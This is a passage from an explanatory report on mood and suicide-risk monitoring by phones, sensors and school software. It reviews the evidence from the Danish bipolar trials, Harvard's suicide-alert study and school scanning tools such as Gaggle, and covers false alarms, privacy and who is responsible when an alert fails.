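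People may also react in the opposite way. Bogdanova and colleagues cite research on physical health trackers in which users quickly gave up on devices that contradicted their view of themselves. None of these studies measured which reaction is more common with predictions about mood.

Seeing their own data can sometimes correct a patient's mistaken belief. A psychiatrist interviewed by Nghiem and colleagues described a patient who expected to sleep much worse without marijuana. The patient tracked their sleep before and after stopping and found it had improved. This is only one clinician's account, and another clinician in the study doubted the accuracy of consumer sleep trackers. Still, the patient had a specific question and drew their own conclusion, which is different from being told what their mood is.

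Some people also worried that patients would define themselves by their results or fixate on them. The teenager who might latch on to a result feared that a passing sadness could become "a thing", and an ethics scholar thought that people told they were depressed might make it part of their identity. Clinicians in New York feared that long-term tracking could make anxious patients obsessive, and a Baylor caregiver thought her daughter would fixate on the results. The nearest thing to evidence is a developer's comparison with diabetes, where, the developer said, constant exposure to glucose readings can improve control of the disease but cause distress. But glucose readings are far more accurate than mood predictions, and patients can act on them immediately.

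People may also change their behaviour because they know the device is recording it. The same teenager said that trying to act a certain way for the devices "might be changing me", and a parent expected the data to be inaccurate for this reason. Bogdanova and colleagues argue that patients might perform for the algorithm, either to show improvement or to have their illness recognised. Detailed explanations could make this easier, because a patient who learns that more journeys lower her score can take extra bus rides before an appointment and appear to be getting better.

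These are concerns rather than measured harms, and much of the teenagers' input comes from that one participant. A trial could collect the same data from everyone, show the predictions to a randomly chosen half, and compare the two groups' worry, self-ratings and behaviour after a few months. If seeing the predictions made people feel worse, the clinic could show them only to clinicians, but patients would then lose the chance to spot errors.

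### Letting patients dispute a result

Some adolescents suggested practical ways to correct errors. One told Sonig and colleagues that a doctor should go through the detected patterns with the patient, who could then say "I actually don't do these things". Another wanted the device to report what it had tracked and prompt the patient to explain it or call it a fluke.

Kostick-Quenet and colleagues propose that a patient, caregivers and clinician write a "personalized road map" together at the start. It would set out which data to monitor, when the patient would see results, what would trigger action and how to handle disagreements. If a watch indicated stress while the patient felt calm, for example, they would discuss sensor errors, the circumstances and symptoms the patient might have missed, without assuming that either the watch or the patient was right. The patient could also choose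 not to receive certain predictions.

The researchers have not tested road maps. They cite studies in which people understood consent forms better and engaged with them more when they could add comments and questions. Those results are encouraging for the consent process, but they don't show that disputing a prediction makes it more accurate or improves care. Road maps would also take up clinicians' time, and families might have to revise them whenever the software or the patient's circumstances changed.

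A clinic would also have to decide how the system should use a patient's corrections. If a patient writes that she stayed in because of a broken leg, the system could show the note to her psychologist, exclude those weeks from the prediction, or use her correction to retrain the model. Retraining might make the predictions more accurate for her, but it would also let a patient who denied every warning train the model to stop giving warnings.

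For this reason, the system should keep the original result next to the patient's note. One of the New York psychiatrists said that bad readings mattered little if a patient felt great and was doing well, as long as the patient was not manic. During mania, people can feel better than ever while sleeping very little, so the patient's account may be least reliable when the sensor data are most useful. Patients with bipolar disorder could decide while they are well how much weight their clinician should give to their account and to the sensor data.

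## Trials in bipolar disorder of monitoring shared with clinicians

People with bipolar disorder have episodes of depression and mania, a state of unusually high mood and energy. If a phone detected the first signs of an episode, a nurse could call the patient and a doctor could adjust treatment before the episode became severe. Researchers in Copenhagen have tested this idea in a series of randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets the monitoring. In the first three, MONARCA I, MONARCA II and RADMIS, patients with monitoring did no better on the main outcomes than patients without it.

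### What patients, phones and nurses did

In all three trials, an alarm reminded patients to rate themselves once a day. They scored their mood from −3 (depressed) to +3 (manic) and recorded their sleep, activity, medication, alcohol, stress and personal early warning signs. A study nurse reviewed the data and contacted patients who seemed to be getting worse.

*Daily electronic self-monitoring in bipolar disorder using smartphones* (Faurholt-Jepsen, Frost and colleagues, 2015) reports the results of MONARCA I, a trial that followed 78 patients for six months. The comparison group received a smartphone without the self-monitoring app. The app also logged movement, calls and text messages, but the nurse based feedback on patients' own ratings, so the trial did not test passive sensing.

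MONARCA II added sensor data. *The effect of smartphone-based monitoring on illness activity in bipolar disorder* (Faurholt-Jepsen, Frost and colleagues, 2019) reports a nine-month comparison of monitoring with standard treatment in 129 former patients of a specialist clinic. The trial's protocol, *Daily electronic monitoring of subjective and objective measures of illness activity* (Faurholt-Jepsen, Vinberg and colleagues, 2014), lists screen use, calls, text messages, steps, location and voice features from phone calls. A model combined these data with the patient's ratings and could send a message advising the patient to contact the nurse. However, the researchers expected about half the patients to use iPhones or other phones that could not supply the sensor data.

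The RADMIS trial recruited patients as they left psychiatric hospital, when the risk of relapse is high. *Reducing the rate of psychiatric Re-ADMISsions in Bipolar Disorder using smartphones* (Faurholt-Jepsen, Tønning and colleagues, 2021) compared six months of monitoring with standard treatment in 98 patients. The app recorded similar sensor data and included self-help exercises based on cognitive behavioural therapy, according to the protocol, *Reducing the rate and duration of Re-ADMISsions* (Faurholt-Jepsen, Frost and colleagues, 2017).

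In MONARCA II and RADMIS, nurses reviewed the data two or three times a week, or more often for patients they were worried about. At first they responded to a mood rating of −2 or worse for two days, or to a change in sleep of at least an hour for more than three days. After two to four weeks, each patient and nurse agreed on personal thresholds. Nurses who saw signs of deterioration advised the patient, then asked the patient to contact their usual doctor, and contacted the doctor themselves if that was not enough.

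### Results for symptoms, readmission and quality of life

Researchers who did not know each patient's group rated depressive symptoms on the Hamilton scale and manic symptoms on the Young scale. The table gives the monitored group's score minus the comparison group's, in points, with 95% confidence intervals. A positive number means the monitored patients had more symptoms.

| Outcome | MONARCA I | MONARCA II | RADMIS |
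|---|---|---|---|
| Depressive symptoms | +2.02 (−0.13 to 4.17) | +0.61 (−0.77 to 2.00) | −0.11 (−2.50 to 2.29) |
| Manic symptoms | No significant difference | −0.25 (−1.10 to 0.59) | +1.89 (0.01 to 3.78) |
| Patients' own questionnaires | No improvement in quality of life | Better quality of life, less stress | Less stress and rumination |

The quality-of-life result for MONARCA I comes from *Scoping review on the identification and evaluation of available digital applications*.

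MONARCA II and RADMIS both recruited about half as many patients as planned, which makes it easier to miss a real benefit. But the researchers had defined three points as the smallest clinically important difference, and none of the intervals for depression includes an improvement that large. A worthwhile average benefit for depressive symptoms is therefore unlikely.

The result for readmission is much less certain. The researchers had hoped that monitoring would cut readmissions from 30% to 15%. The readmission rate in the monitored group was 1.05 times that of the comparison group, with an interval from 0.54 to 1.91, so the true effect could range from a reduction of nearly half to nearly a doubling.

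The improvements in stress and quality of life may be real, since patients may feel safer when a nurse is following their data. But patients knew which group they were in, and those who received the app may have expected to feel better.

### Signs of harm

In MONARCA I, monitored patients tended to have more lasting depressive symptoms (p = 0.066), and in some subgroup analyses they had significantly more depressive symptoms and fewer manic ones. Secondary analyses of MONARCA II again found a higher risk of depressive episodes and a lower risk of manic ones. Rating a low mood every day might make some patients dwell on it. Monitoring might also have made patients better at noticing symptoms and reporting them to the researchers, in which case their depression would only have seemed worse.

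In RADMIS, by contrast, monitored patients had more manic symptoms than the comparison group but no more depressive symptoms. *Mood Monitoring, Mood Tracking, and Ambulatory Assessment Interventions* (Astill Wright, Shajan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the trial lost 53% of its comparison group but only 22% of its monitored group. If the patients who left differed from those who stayed, their departure could have distorted the symptom scores in either direction. The readmission figures are more reliable because they come from a national register that also covers patients who dropped out.

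Astill Wright and colleagues also pooled the three Danish trials with two trials of other mood-monitoring programmes. They found no significant effect on depressive symptoms (−0.08 standard deviations, interval −0.31 to 0.15) or manic symptoms (−0.16, interval −0.34 to 0.01). This gives some reassurance about the average patient but doesn't rule out harm to a minority. The pooled programmes also included nurse contact, coaching or other support, which could have offset any harm from the monitoring itself. A parallel RADMIS trial of 120 patients with depression found no effect on readmission or depressive symptoms, but three participants found the monitoring stressful.

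### From signal to benefit

Monitoring can prevent an episode only if the system detects a warning sign, staff notice it in time, they reach the patient, and the treatment that follows works. Suppose 100 patients are heading for readmission. The percentages below are invented.

| Step | Success rate | Patients still on course to benefit |
|---|---|---|
| The system detects the warning sign | 70% | 70 |
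| A nurse notices in time | 80% | 56 |
| The nurse reaches the patient | 80% | 45 |
| The response prevents readmission | 30% | 13 |

This service would prevent only 13 of 100 readmissions, although most of its steps usually work. Perfect detection would raise the number to 19, while doubling the success rate of the response would raise it to 27. A better prediction model may therefore be a poor investment for a clinic that can do little to help the patients it identifies.

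By the same arithmetic, RADMIS was very ambitious. Halving readmissions would require preventing 50 of every 100, but the nurse in this example reaches only 45. Preventing 13 of every 100 readmissions would lower a 30% readmission rate to about 26%. A trial would need nearly 4,000 patients, about 40 times as many as RADMIS had, for an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

### Where the Danish trials may have failed

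All three trials compared the whole process with care that did not include it, so their main results cannot show which step failed, though their protocols suggest weak points at each step.

The monitoring may have been poor at detecting deterioration. Patients rated themselves on 73% of days in MONARCA II and 81% in RADMIS, which is good, but the missing days may have come when they were most unwell. The researchers also kept adjusting MONARCA II's prediction model during the trial, so the results do not apply to any single version of it. The RADMIS researchers left suicidal thoughts out of the daily questions, citing ethical concerns and expecting other ratings to reveal a deterioration.

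Clinicians could be slow to notice a change in mood. Suppose a nurse checks the data on Monday and Thursday mornings, and a patient's mood falls to −2 on Thursday evening. The patient reaches the two-day threshold on Friday, but the nurse doesn't see this until Monday, about three and a half days after the fall. An automatic message could shorten the delay, but only if the model detected the change and the patient responded.

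In RADMIS, nurses were to advise patients with acute or severe symptoms to contact the psychiatric emergency service, so contact depended on both the nurse and the patient. A patient who is becoming manic may feel well and see no reason to contact the service.

Clinicians' response to the monitoring data may be the weakest step for depression. Faurholt-Jepsen and colleagues note in the RADMIS protocol that only a few drugs have proven effects on bipolar depression and that psychological treatments have mixed results. Patients in the comparison groups were also receiving treatment, which left less room for improvement.

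### Why a null result leaves the prediction untested

The effect of monitoring on patients' health is a poor measure of a model's accuracy. A correct warning does not help a patient if the nurse sees it too late or the treatment fails, and regular calls from a nurse might help patients even if the warnings were no better than chance.

Accuracy is also hard to measure among patients whose clinicians act on the warnings. If a nurse responds to a correct warning and prevents an episode, the warning will look like a false alarm in the records. Data from MONARCA II could help avoid this problem, because its app also collected sensor data from comparison patients with suitable phones. Researchers could run a fixed model on those data and count how many episodes it would have predicted, since no nurse was acting on its warnings.

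Readmission has another drawback as an outcome. A doctor who learns early that a patient is becoming manic may arrange a short hospital stay to prevent a longer and more dangerous episode. That stay would count as a failure in the trial, even if it was good care.

None of this is evidence that the predictions were right. Models in other studies have often predicted little better than a patient's own average, so poor detection could plausibly explain the Danish results. To test this, a trial would have to record, for each episode, whether a warning came first, when the nurse saw it, whether she reached the patient and how treatment changed.

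### Trials that separate monitoring from clinical feedback

The Copenhagen team's latest trial, SmartBipolar, comes closer to testing the steps separately. *The effect of smartphone-based monitoring and treatment including clinical feedback* (Faurholt-Jepsen, Risom and colleagues, March 2026) reported results for 201 patients, most of whom had had bipolar disorder for many years. All monitored their mood daily for six months. One group also received therapy exercises and feedback from clinicians, another received the exercises without the feedback, and the rest only monitored their mood.

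The groups did not differ in mood instability, the main outcome (difference 0, with an interval from −0.16 to 0.16), or in quality of life, stress, or self-reported depressive or manic symptoms. Comparing the two groups with exercises isolates the effect of the clinicians' feedback, which made no measurable difference. The trial does not show whether the clinicians had too little useful information, acted too late or had no effective treatment to offer.

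Faurholt-Jepsen and colleagues conclude that smartphone-based monitoring and treatment had neither positive nor negative effects. The trial cannot support that conclusion about monitoring itself, because every group was monitored. If daily ratings made everyone slightly more depressed, the three groups would still have similar results. It therefore remains unclear whether monitoring caused harm in the earlier trials.

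A German trial, SBAA-BD, was designed to test whether patients do better when their psychiatrists see the warning signs. *Effectiveness of smartphone-based ambulatory assessment (SBAA-BD)* (Mühlbauer, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) describes a plan in which phones monitor two groups in the same way for 18 months, but psychiatrists treating the comparison group do not see the warning signs. The main outcome is how long patients go without a new episode. Because the monitoring is the same, any difference between the groups should come from what happens after detection.

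*Cross-Platform Availability of Smartphone Sensors for Depression Indication Systems* (Leimhofer, Petrovic and colleagues, 2025) describes MENTINA, a forthcoming EU-funded trial that will extend this research to depression in Denmark, Germany and Spain. For a year, participants are to use an app based on the one in MONARCA II and RADMIS. It collects sensor data, asks the PHQ-2 questions every day and gives the full PHQ-9 every two weeks. A nurse could often see a decline from these frequent questionnaires alone. To show that the sensors help, the trial would need a comparison group that answers the same questionnaires and receives the same support without sensor monitoring.

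### The missing test of explanations

None of these trials tested whether adding an explanation to a warning improves patients' health. Patients in the Danish trials could see graphs of their own ratings, but the researchers did not compare warnings with and without explanations.

A direct test would give every patient the same monitoring and every nurse the same warnings, then add reasons, such as "sleep fell from seven hours to five for four nights", to a randomly chosen half. The reasons could improve the response by helping the nurse know what to ask about. They could not help patients the system missed, and they might make false alarms more convincing, as explanations of wrong advice did in some experiments with other kinds of AI.

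Such a trial would have to be very large to detect an effect on readmission. If explanations raised the success rate of the response from 30% to 40% in the invented example, the service would prevent 18 of 100 readmissions instead of 13. The overall readmission rate would fall by only 1.3 percentage points, and a trial would need about 33,000 patients to detect that. A more realistic trial could measure whether nurses contacted the right patients sooner and whether doctors changed their treatment.

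## Suicide-risk alerts after hospital discharge and in schools

The nurses in the Danish trials usually had days to act on a warning, but people responding to a suicide warning may have only hours. A mistaken warning can also lead to police visiting a teenager's home. Two kinds of American programme already act on such warnings. Researchers led by the Harvard psychologist Matthew Nock survey patients who have just left hospital and phone those who report a strong intention to kill themselves. Many school districts pay for software, such as Gaggle and GoGuardian Beacon, that scans what pupils write and search for on school accounts and devices.

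The weeks after discharge are a sensible time to monitor people. *Predicting suicide death among veterans after psychiatric hospitalization using transformer based models* covers 197,581 US veterans, 561 of whom died by suicide within 180 days of leaving hospital. The suicide rate in the first week was 891 per 100,000 person-years in one study period and 1,195 in the other, about eight times the rate between days 90 and 180. Yet few patients with depression complete a psychiatric appointment within 30 days of a suicide-related emergency visit or hospital stay, according to Psychiatric News' *Few Patients With Depression Complete Psychiatric Follow-Up After Suicide-Related ED Visit*.

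### Surveys six times a day

Nock's team predicted 75% of suicide attempts in the week before they happened, according to *Harvard study predicts most suicide attempts a week in advance* (2026), an article on the university's own news site, FAS Current. The team predicted 87% of a wider set of events that included hospital stays to prevent an attempt. The more than 600 participants were adults who had received emergency psychiatric treatment and young people aged 12 to 19 who had been inpatients because of suicidal thoughts or behaviour.

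An app sent participants six optional surveys a day for three months, then one a day for another three. Each survey had 20 questions, answered on a slider from 0 to 10. Three covered suicidal thinking (urge, intent and ability to resist), and the other 17 covered states such as feeling hopeless, trapped, agitated or energetic. The predictions therefore came mainly from self-reports. The only passive data the article mentions are how long participants took to open a survey after the prompt and how long they took to finish it. FAS Current doesn't report how much this timing improved the predictions. Nock's laboratory is also studying wearable sensors, but the 75% figure doesn't show that a watch can predict a suicide attempt.

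Agitation was a much stronger sign of risk than depression. Each extra point on the agitation slider was associated with an 11% higher likelihood of an attempt. If that increase compounds, a person who answers 10 is about 2.8 times as likely to attempt suicide as one who answers 0, though a weekly risk of 0.5% would still rise only to 1.4%. Phone and watch models trained on depression scores could miss this increase, because a person's agitation could rise sharply while their depression score hardly changed.

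### Sensitivity without specificity

The 75% is the model's sensitivity, which isn't enough to judge it by, because a program that flagged every patient every week would predict 100% of attempts. FAS Current doesn't report specificity, positive predictive value, or whether the researchers tested the model on new patients or on later weeks from the same patients. Some patients attempt suicide more than once, so splitting the data at random could inflate the results if the model learned to recognise those patients.

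If researchers count an attempt as predicted when any survey in the previous week triggered a flag, they should also count false alarms over the whole week. A model that wrongly flagged 10% of safe patients each day, with errors independent from one day to the next, would flag 52% of safe patients at least once in a week.

Many participants answered too rarely for surveys to monitor them reliably. Only "nearly 500" of the 600-plus ever completed a full survey with the questions about feelings. An earlier paper, *Intervening on High-Risk Responses During Ecological Momentary Assessment of Suicidal Thoughts* (Bentley, Millner and colleagues, 2023), appears to come from the same project, since the grant, recruitment and survey schedule match. It reports an average of 143 completed surveys per person in the first three months, about 28% of the 504 prompts in a full course. Suppose a model predicts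 30 of 40 attempts among people who are still answering and misses all ten attempts among people who have stopped. Its sensitivity is 75% if the researchers leave out those ten and 60% if they include them.

The live alert system further complicates the result, because a clinician phoned when a participant reported high intent. If the call helped, a correct prediction could look like a false alarm, as in the Danish trials. But the call could also lead to a hospital stay, which would count as one of the events in the 87% figure. The participant's answer would then have been used to make the prediction and also helped to cause the predicted outcome. Bentley and colleagues describe emergency referrals as rare, so this may have affected only a few cases.

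A simple rule that flags anyone whose latest answer shows strong intent might do nearly as well as the model, but the article doesn't compare the two. Research on a related outcome suggests it should. *Predicting Next-Day Passive Suicidal Ideation in At-Risk Youth* concludes that simpler models may be enough to predict whether a young person will have thoughts the next day such as wishing to be dead.

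ESSSB20's *Old and New Approaches in Preventing Suicide and Self-Harm*, a set of conference abstracts, describes a smaller study of passive monitoring that reported a more complete measure of performance. Barrigon and colleagues studied 225 patients at risk of suicide. Their algorithm used changes in behaviour recorded by the patients' phones to predict risk within one week, with an AUC of 0.78. Over six months, about 18 patients (8%) attempted suicide and about 14 (6.2%) went to an emergency department for psychiatric care. With so few cases, different outcomes for a few patients could have changed the AUC noticeably.

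### False alarms among patients and pupils

Suppose 1,000 recently discharged patients make five suicide attempts in a week. This rate is invented but not far from the one in Barrigon and colleagues' study, where 8% over six months is about three per 1,000 each week. Suppose also that a model has the reported sensitivity of 75% and a specificity of 90%. The table compares these patients with an invented group of 10,000 pupils who also make five attempts in a week.

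| Group | Specificity | True flags | False flags | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 patients | 90% | 4 | 100 | 3.6% |
| 10,000 pupils | 90% | 4 | 1,000 | 0.4% |
| 10,000 pupils | 99% | 4 | 100 | 3.6% |
| 10,000 pupils | 99.9% | 4 | 10 | 27% |

Attempts are ten times rarer among the pupils, so the same model gives ten times as many false flags for each true one. The model would need 99% specificity in a school to match the hospital's results, and even at 99.9% most of its flags would be false. In every row, the model misses about one of the five attempts.

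A specificity of 90% may be too optimistic. If the risk scores of both groups of patients follow bell curves of the same width, a model with an AUC of 0.78 has a specificity of only about 66% when its sensitivity is 75%. It would raise about 340 false flags a week among the 1,000 patients. A specificity of 90% at the same sensitivity would require an AUC of about 0.92.

Suicide deaths are even harder to predict than attempts. About 20 per 100,000 of the veterans died by suicide in the first week after discharge. In a group of 100,000, a model with 75% sensitivity and 90% specificity would correctly flag 15 of those 20 patients and wrongly flag about 10,000 others.

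Monitoring can still be useful despite these figures. Someone who reports feeling trapped and hopeless may need a phone call even if they would never have attempted suicide, so many of the "false" flags would still lead to useful contact. Whether a service can accept 100 of them a week depends on how it responds to each one. Texting patients their own safety plans costs almost nothing. Half-hour phone calls would take 50 hours a week for 100 flags and 500 hours for 1,000, the work of about 12 full-time counsellors. If every flag led to a police visit, officers would visit about 27 people for each one who was going to attempt suicide.

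### How the Harvard team answered alerts

The alerts that Bentley and colleagues describe depended on one question rather than a prediction model. People rated how strongly they intended to kill themselves that day, and a rating of 8 or more out of 10 triggered a fixed sequence of steps.

1. The app told the participant that it would show their safety plan, send a message in about 15 minutes and perhaps arrange a phone call. It then asked directly whether they were going to kill themselves that day.
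2. If the answer was "no", the app showed the safety plan. If it was "yes" or "don't know", the app advised them to call their clinician, call emergency services or go to the nearest emergency room.
3. The software notified a team of clinical psychologists, who phoned between 9 a.m. and 9 p.m., seven days a week. For adolescents, they phoned a parent first.
4. The psychologist asked about current intent and plans, then went through the safety plan with the participant or, in rare cases, connected them with emergency services.
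5. If nobody answered, the team called and texted again and tried the contacts the participant had named. Calling emergency services was a last resort.

The rule is completely transparent to the staff, who know which answer triggered the alert and can ask about it. Participants knew that worrying answers could lead to a call, but the researchers did not tell them the threshold at the start. Experts disagree about how much to disclose. For the *Consensus Statement on Ethical & Safety Practices for Conducting Digital Monitoring Studies*, Nock, Kleiman and colleagues (2020) surveyed a panel that included scientists, clinicians, lawyers and people who had been suicidal. Most thought participants should know what monitoring and interventions to expect, but some feared that people who knew the details could avoid triggering a response.

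Participants could learn the rule anyway, because the messages appeared as soon as they chose 8. They could then go back and lower their answer, and adolescents did so significantly more often than adults. Some teenagers may have wanted to keep a parent from getting a call, and the messages may also have made some reconsider what they meant. The software had already notified staff of the first answer, so lowering it did not erase the warning.

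Being contacted did not make people less likely to complete later surveys. Ratings of intent tended to fall after an intervention, but Bentley and colleagues could not tell whether the call had helped, whether people gave lower ratings to avoid another one, or whether very high ratings would have fallen anyway. Every answer of 8 or more led to an intervention, so the study had no comparison group and can't show whether the alerts prevented suicide attempts.

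### What school software scans

Unlike these patients, pupils are not asked how they feel. Gaggle scans email, documents and other files in school-provided Google or Microsoft accounts. GoGuardian Beacon scans searches and other browser activity on school-managed accounts and devices. A search about suicide, a message to a friend or a line in a story can raise a flag. Flags from both tools lead to action, although neither tool records behaviour such as sleep or movement.

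A March 2025 investigation by the Seattle Times and the Associated Press reported that when Gaggle's software flags text, a reviewer at the company checks it. The company then emails the school or, if the danger seems urgent, phones its staff. In rare cases when nobody answers, the company may ask the police to check on the pupil.

Other companies don't always include a human reviewer. In *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth*, O'Daffer, Liu and Bloss (2025) examined the websites of 14 companies that monitor pupils. Twelve offered monitoring around the clock and ten used AI to raise flags, but only six had a team of people to review them. Without such a team, a counsellor or head teacher has to work out which flags suggest a pupil is at risk and which come from ordinary schoolwork.

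The companies treat their detection methods as proprietary, so a school usually can't inspect them before buying the software. A reviewer can see the text that triggered an alert, but the school can't learn from this how many pupils in danger the software missed.

### Rescues, false alarms and exposure

In December 2024, The New York Times reported a rescue and a false alarm. In Neosho, Missouri, a 16-year-old girl used her school laptop at night to tell a friend that she planned to kill herself. The software alerted the school's head counsellor, who contacted the police, and an officer woke the girl's mother. The girl had already harmed herself, and they took her to hospital. In the false alarm, police visited another family at night because the software had flagged a poem their teenage daughter had written years earlier.

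The first case is good evidence that an alert can reach a family in time to help, but nobody knows how often this happens. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Student Activity Monitoring for Suicide Risk* (2023), by Ayer and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, found very little evidence on either the benefits or the risks of such monitoring. A company that counts the alerts that led to a pupil in distress still can't tell how many of those pupils would have died without one.

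District records give some idea of the number of false alarms. The Associated Press reported in August 2025 that Gaggle had raised more than 1,200 incidents in Lawrence, Kansas, over ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be of no concern, including more than 200 that came from homework. The remaining third is a far higher share than in the table above, but the table counts only pupils who would attempt suicide within a week. The officials counted any alert they thought deserved attention, including alerts about problems other than suicide.

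According to the same report, nearly 500 Gaggle alerts in Polk County, Florida, led to 72 involuntary psychiatric examinations over four years, or roughly one for every seven alerts. Some of those pupils may have been in immediate danger, but being taken away against their will could frighten the others out of telling an adult if they need help later.

Police contact seems to be common across the country. In *Hidden Harms* (2022), a survey by the Center for Democracy & Technology, 44% of teachers in schools with monitoring knew of at least one pupil whom the police had contacted because of it. This figure is not the share of alerts that lead to police contact, since a teacher would answer "yes" after a single case in a school of 1,000.

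In the same survey, 29% of LGBTQ pupils said monitoring had revealed their own sexual orientation or gender identity, or that of someone they knew. Many of these answers could refer to one widely known incident, so the figure doesn't measure the share of pupils exposed. In the files that the Seattle Times and the Associated Press obtained, at least six pupils had potentially been exposed to school officials after writing about being gay or transgender, or about distress over their gender. A counsellor who phones home about a suicide alert may also have to tell parents what the pupil wrote, even if the pupil was hiding it from them.

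Part of this problem came from the words Gaggle scanned for, which included "gay" and "lesbian", partly to detect bullying. The education news site The 74 reported in January 2023 that the company had dropped such terms. Removing them stops a pupil's identity from raising a flag on its own, but doesn't protect a pupil who mentions that identity in a message about suicide, so a school also needs a rule on what staff may tell parents. The simplest rule is to tell parents only about the danger.

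Stored alerts also create a privacy risk. The reporters requested records from the school district in Vancouver, Washington, and received nearly 3,500 unredacted documents about pupils. The pupils had written about depression, addiction and eating disorders, often believing that their writing was private. Unless someone deletes it, a false alert can stay on file for years, even if it was found to be wrong within minutes.

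### Nights, weekends and holidays

Responding to data collected overnight requires someone to be awake. The panel surveyed by Nock and colleagues strongly agreed (94%) that a research team should respond within 24 hours of receiving a sign of imminent risk, and 72% supported a 12-hour limit. According to the statement, though, a small team may be unable to cover the hours from 9 p.m. to 9 a.m.

For systems without automatic alerts, the panel recommended reviewing the data at least every weekday. If a patient reports strong intent at 6 p.m. on Friday, after that day's review, the team might not read the answer until 9 a.m. on Monday, 63 hours later. If the team then takes the full 24 hours allowed to respond, the call could come about three and a half days after the patient's report and still meet both standards.

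Bentley and colleagues did much better, first trying to reach people an average of three hours after a high-risk answer. The standard deviation was 4.8 hours, so some people must have waited far longer. Anyone who answered just after 9 p.m. could have waited until morning. Even three hours may be too slow for some crises. *Smartphone-based text obtained via passive sensing* notes that suicide risk can escalate within minutes. The automatic safety plan matters most while people are waiting to be contacted.

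Schools have much less cover. A school that is open seven hours a day, 180 days a year, has staff on site for 14% of all hours. A district that buys round-the-clock scanning must decide who will respond to alerts during the other 86%. If alerts go to a counsellor's personal phone, she is on call every night without relief. If nobody responds, a worried reviewer at the company may have no option but to call the police, whereas the same message sent during school hours might lead to a conversation with someone the pupil knows.

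The expert panel was evenly split on whether to request a police visit when a participant was at high risk. Some called it "the last possible option" and pointed out that police use force more often against people from ethnic minorities. A school district could avoid many of these visits by paying for a night-time crisis counsellor, who would phone the pupil or a parent first. If it can't afford one, it could switch off alerts outside school hours and tell families clearly that nobody is monitoring then. Some warnings would wait until morning, but parents would know not to rely on the system during those hours.

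### Responsibility for missed and false alerts

A suicide-risk alert can fail at several points, and different people control them. A clinic or school could assign responsibility for each point in advance to the people who control it, because after a death it is easy to blame whoever last looked at the screen.

| Failure | Example | Who should be responsible |
|---|---|---|
| The system raises no flag | A pupil writes about suicide on her own phone | Whoever chose the system and explained its limits to families |
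| The alert goes to the wrong place | A counsellor leaves in June and alerts still go to her address | A named administrator, who sends a test alert every week |
| Nobody reads it in time | An urgent alert arrives on a public holiday | The manager who sets the rota |
| A reviewer misjudges it | Staff dismiss a farewell note as creative writing | The reviewer's supervisor, who checks a sample of dismissed alerts |
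| Nobody can reach the person | The phone number is out of date | The staff member who keeps contact details current |

Someone also has to be responsible for setting the alert threshold. According to the discussion guide to PRIM&R's *Ethical Challenges in Suicide Research with Matthew Nock, PhD*, a podcast on research ethics, Nock's team intervenes at a stated intent of 8 out of 10 but accepts that others might choose differently. At 7, the team would make more calls and probably miss fewer people. Neither number comes from a measured probability of an attempt, and the expert panel warned that strong stated intent doesn't necessarily mean a high probability. The choice therefore depends partly on how many false alarms a service is willing to handle, and its managers and clinicians should decide that. A software company that sets the threshold has different incentives, because the public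 is more likely to hear about one missed death than about 1,000 unnecessary calls.

Someone should also be responsible for following up false alerts. If police wake a family over an old poem, that person should explain the mistake to the pupil, correct her record and find out why the reviewer let the alert through. A school that counts only the pupils it helped won't notice if its false alerts fall mostly on one group, as the errors did in the depression model that Adler and colleagues audited.

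To find the suicide attempts that an alert system missed, a clinic has to start from the attempts and trace each step back, because reviewing every alert won't reveal them. A trial in bipolar disorder would have to do the same for each episode. A school can do this after any suicide-related hospital stay it knows about. One school will have too few cases to estimate sensitivity, so districts would have to pool them. A company that wants to advertise its success could reasonably be asked to publish the results.

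### When the data stop arriving

When a patient stops answering, an app can't detect whether she has recovered, lost her phone, gone back into hospital or reached a crisis. Bentley and colleagues' staff tried to reach participants after three days without data, mainly to fix technical problems and encourage them to resume. After five unanswered contact attempts over 26 days, the researchers classed them as lost to follow-up. That is reasonable in a study, but a clinic that has told a patient it is monitoring her has to treat 26 days of silence as a possible crisis.

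Missing data can carry information, as the gaps in MONDY did for some patients. *Predicting short-term suicidal thoughts in adolescents using machine learning* describes models that used missing surveys as an input. The researchers texted daily surveys to 78 adolescents for four weeks after they left hospital, and the best model predicted next-day suicidal thoughts with an AUC of 0.86. The participants supplied 1,621 observations, about three-quarters of the possible total, so the models had many missing surveys to learn from.

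How strongly to react when a patient stops answering also depends on the base rate of suicide attempts. Suppose that five of 1,000 patients will attempt suicide this week, and that three of those five stop answering, as do 20% of the other 995. Then 202 patients have stopped answering, and three of them, about 1.5%, will attempt suicide this week.

| This week | Will attempt suicide | Will not | Share who will |
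|---|---|---|---|
| Stops answering | 3 | 199 | 1.5% |
| Keeps answering | 2 | 796 | 0.25% |

In this example, a silent patient is six times as likely to attempt suicide as one who keeps answering, but more than 98% of silent patients will not make an attempt. A friendly text followed by a phone call would be a proportionate response, while sending police to all 202 silent patients would be excessive. The response could be faster for someone whose last answers showed strong suicidal intent. The expert panel recommended agreeing with each participant, before monitoring starts, on a plan for when they don't reply, and contacting a parent when a high-risk adolescent can't be reached.

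If patients can mark planned breaks in the app, the clinic can call only about unexplained gaps. When a patient's answers stop, a clinician who sees a flat line or a green light may assume that the patient is well. The screen should instead show no risk estimate and state when the data stopped, for example "no data since Tuesday".

Schools can't use silence in this way. A pupil who writes nothing about suicide on her school account may be well, or she may have learned that adults read it and moved the conversation to her own phone. The software records the same thing in both cases. Each widely discussed false alarm gives pupils another reason to switch to their own phones, and those with the most to hide, including LGBTQ pupils with hostile parents, have the strongest reason. A school may therefore see fewer alerts even if its pupils' mental health hasn't improved. An anonymous questionnaire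 once or twice a year would help the school tell the difference.

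## What European and American rules require of such a tool

Suppose a company sells an app that logs a phone's location every five minutes, counts screen unlocks and estimates sleep. After two weeks it shows the chance that the user would score 10 or more on the PHQ-9, and the three features that contributed most to that estimate. A psychiatrist uses it with patients, a university counselling service uses it with students, and other people download it themselves. The model is the same in all three cases, but regulators look first at what the developer says the product is for and who will use it. The table gives the app's likely status in December 2026.

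| User | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Psychiatrist | Medical device, and high-risk under the AI Act from August 2028 | Medical device, because it analyses repeated sensor readings |
| University counselling service | The same, but possibly unlawful if it screens students using biometric data | The same, though student-records law usually replaces health privacy law |
| User alone | Medical device if it claims to estimate depression, otherwise a lifestyle app | Medical device if it claims to estimate depression, otherwise a "general wellness" product |

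### Medical device law in Europe

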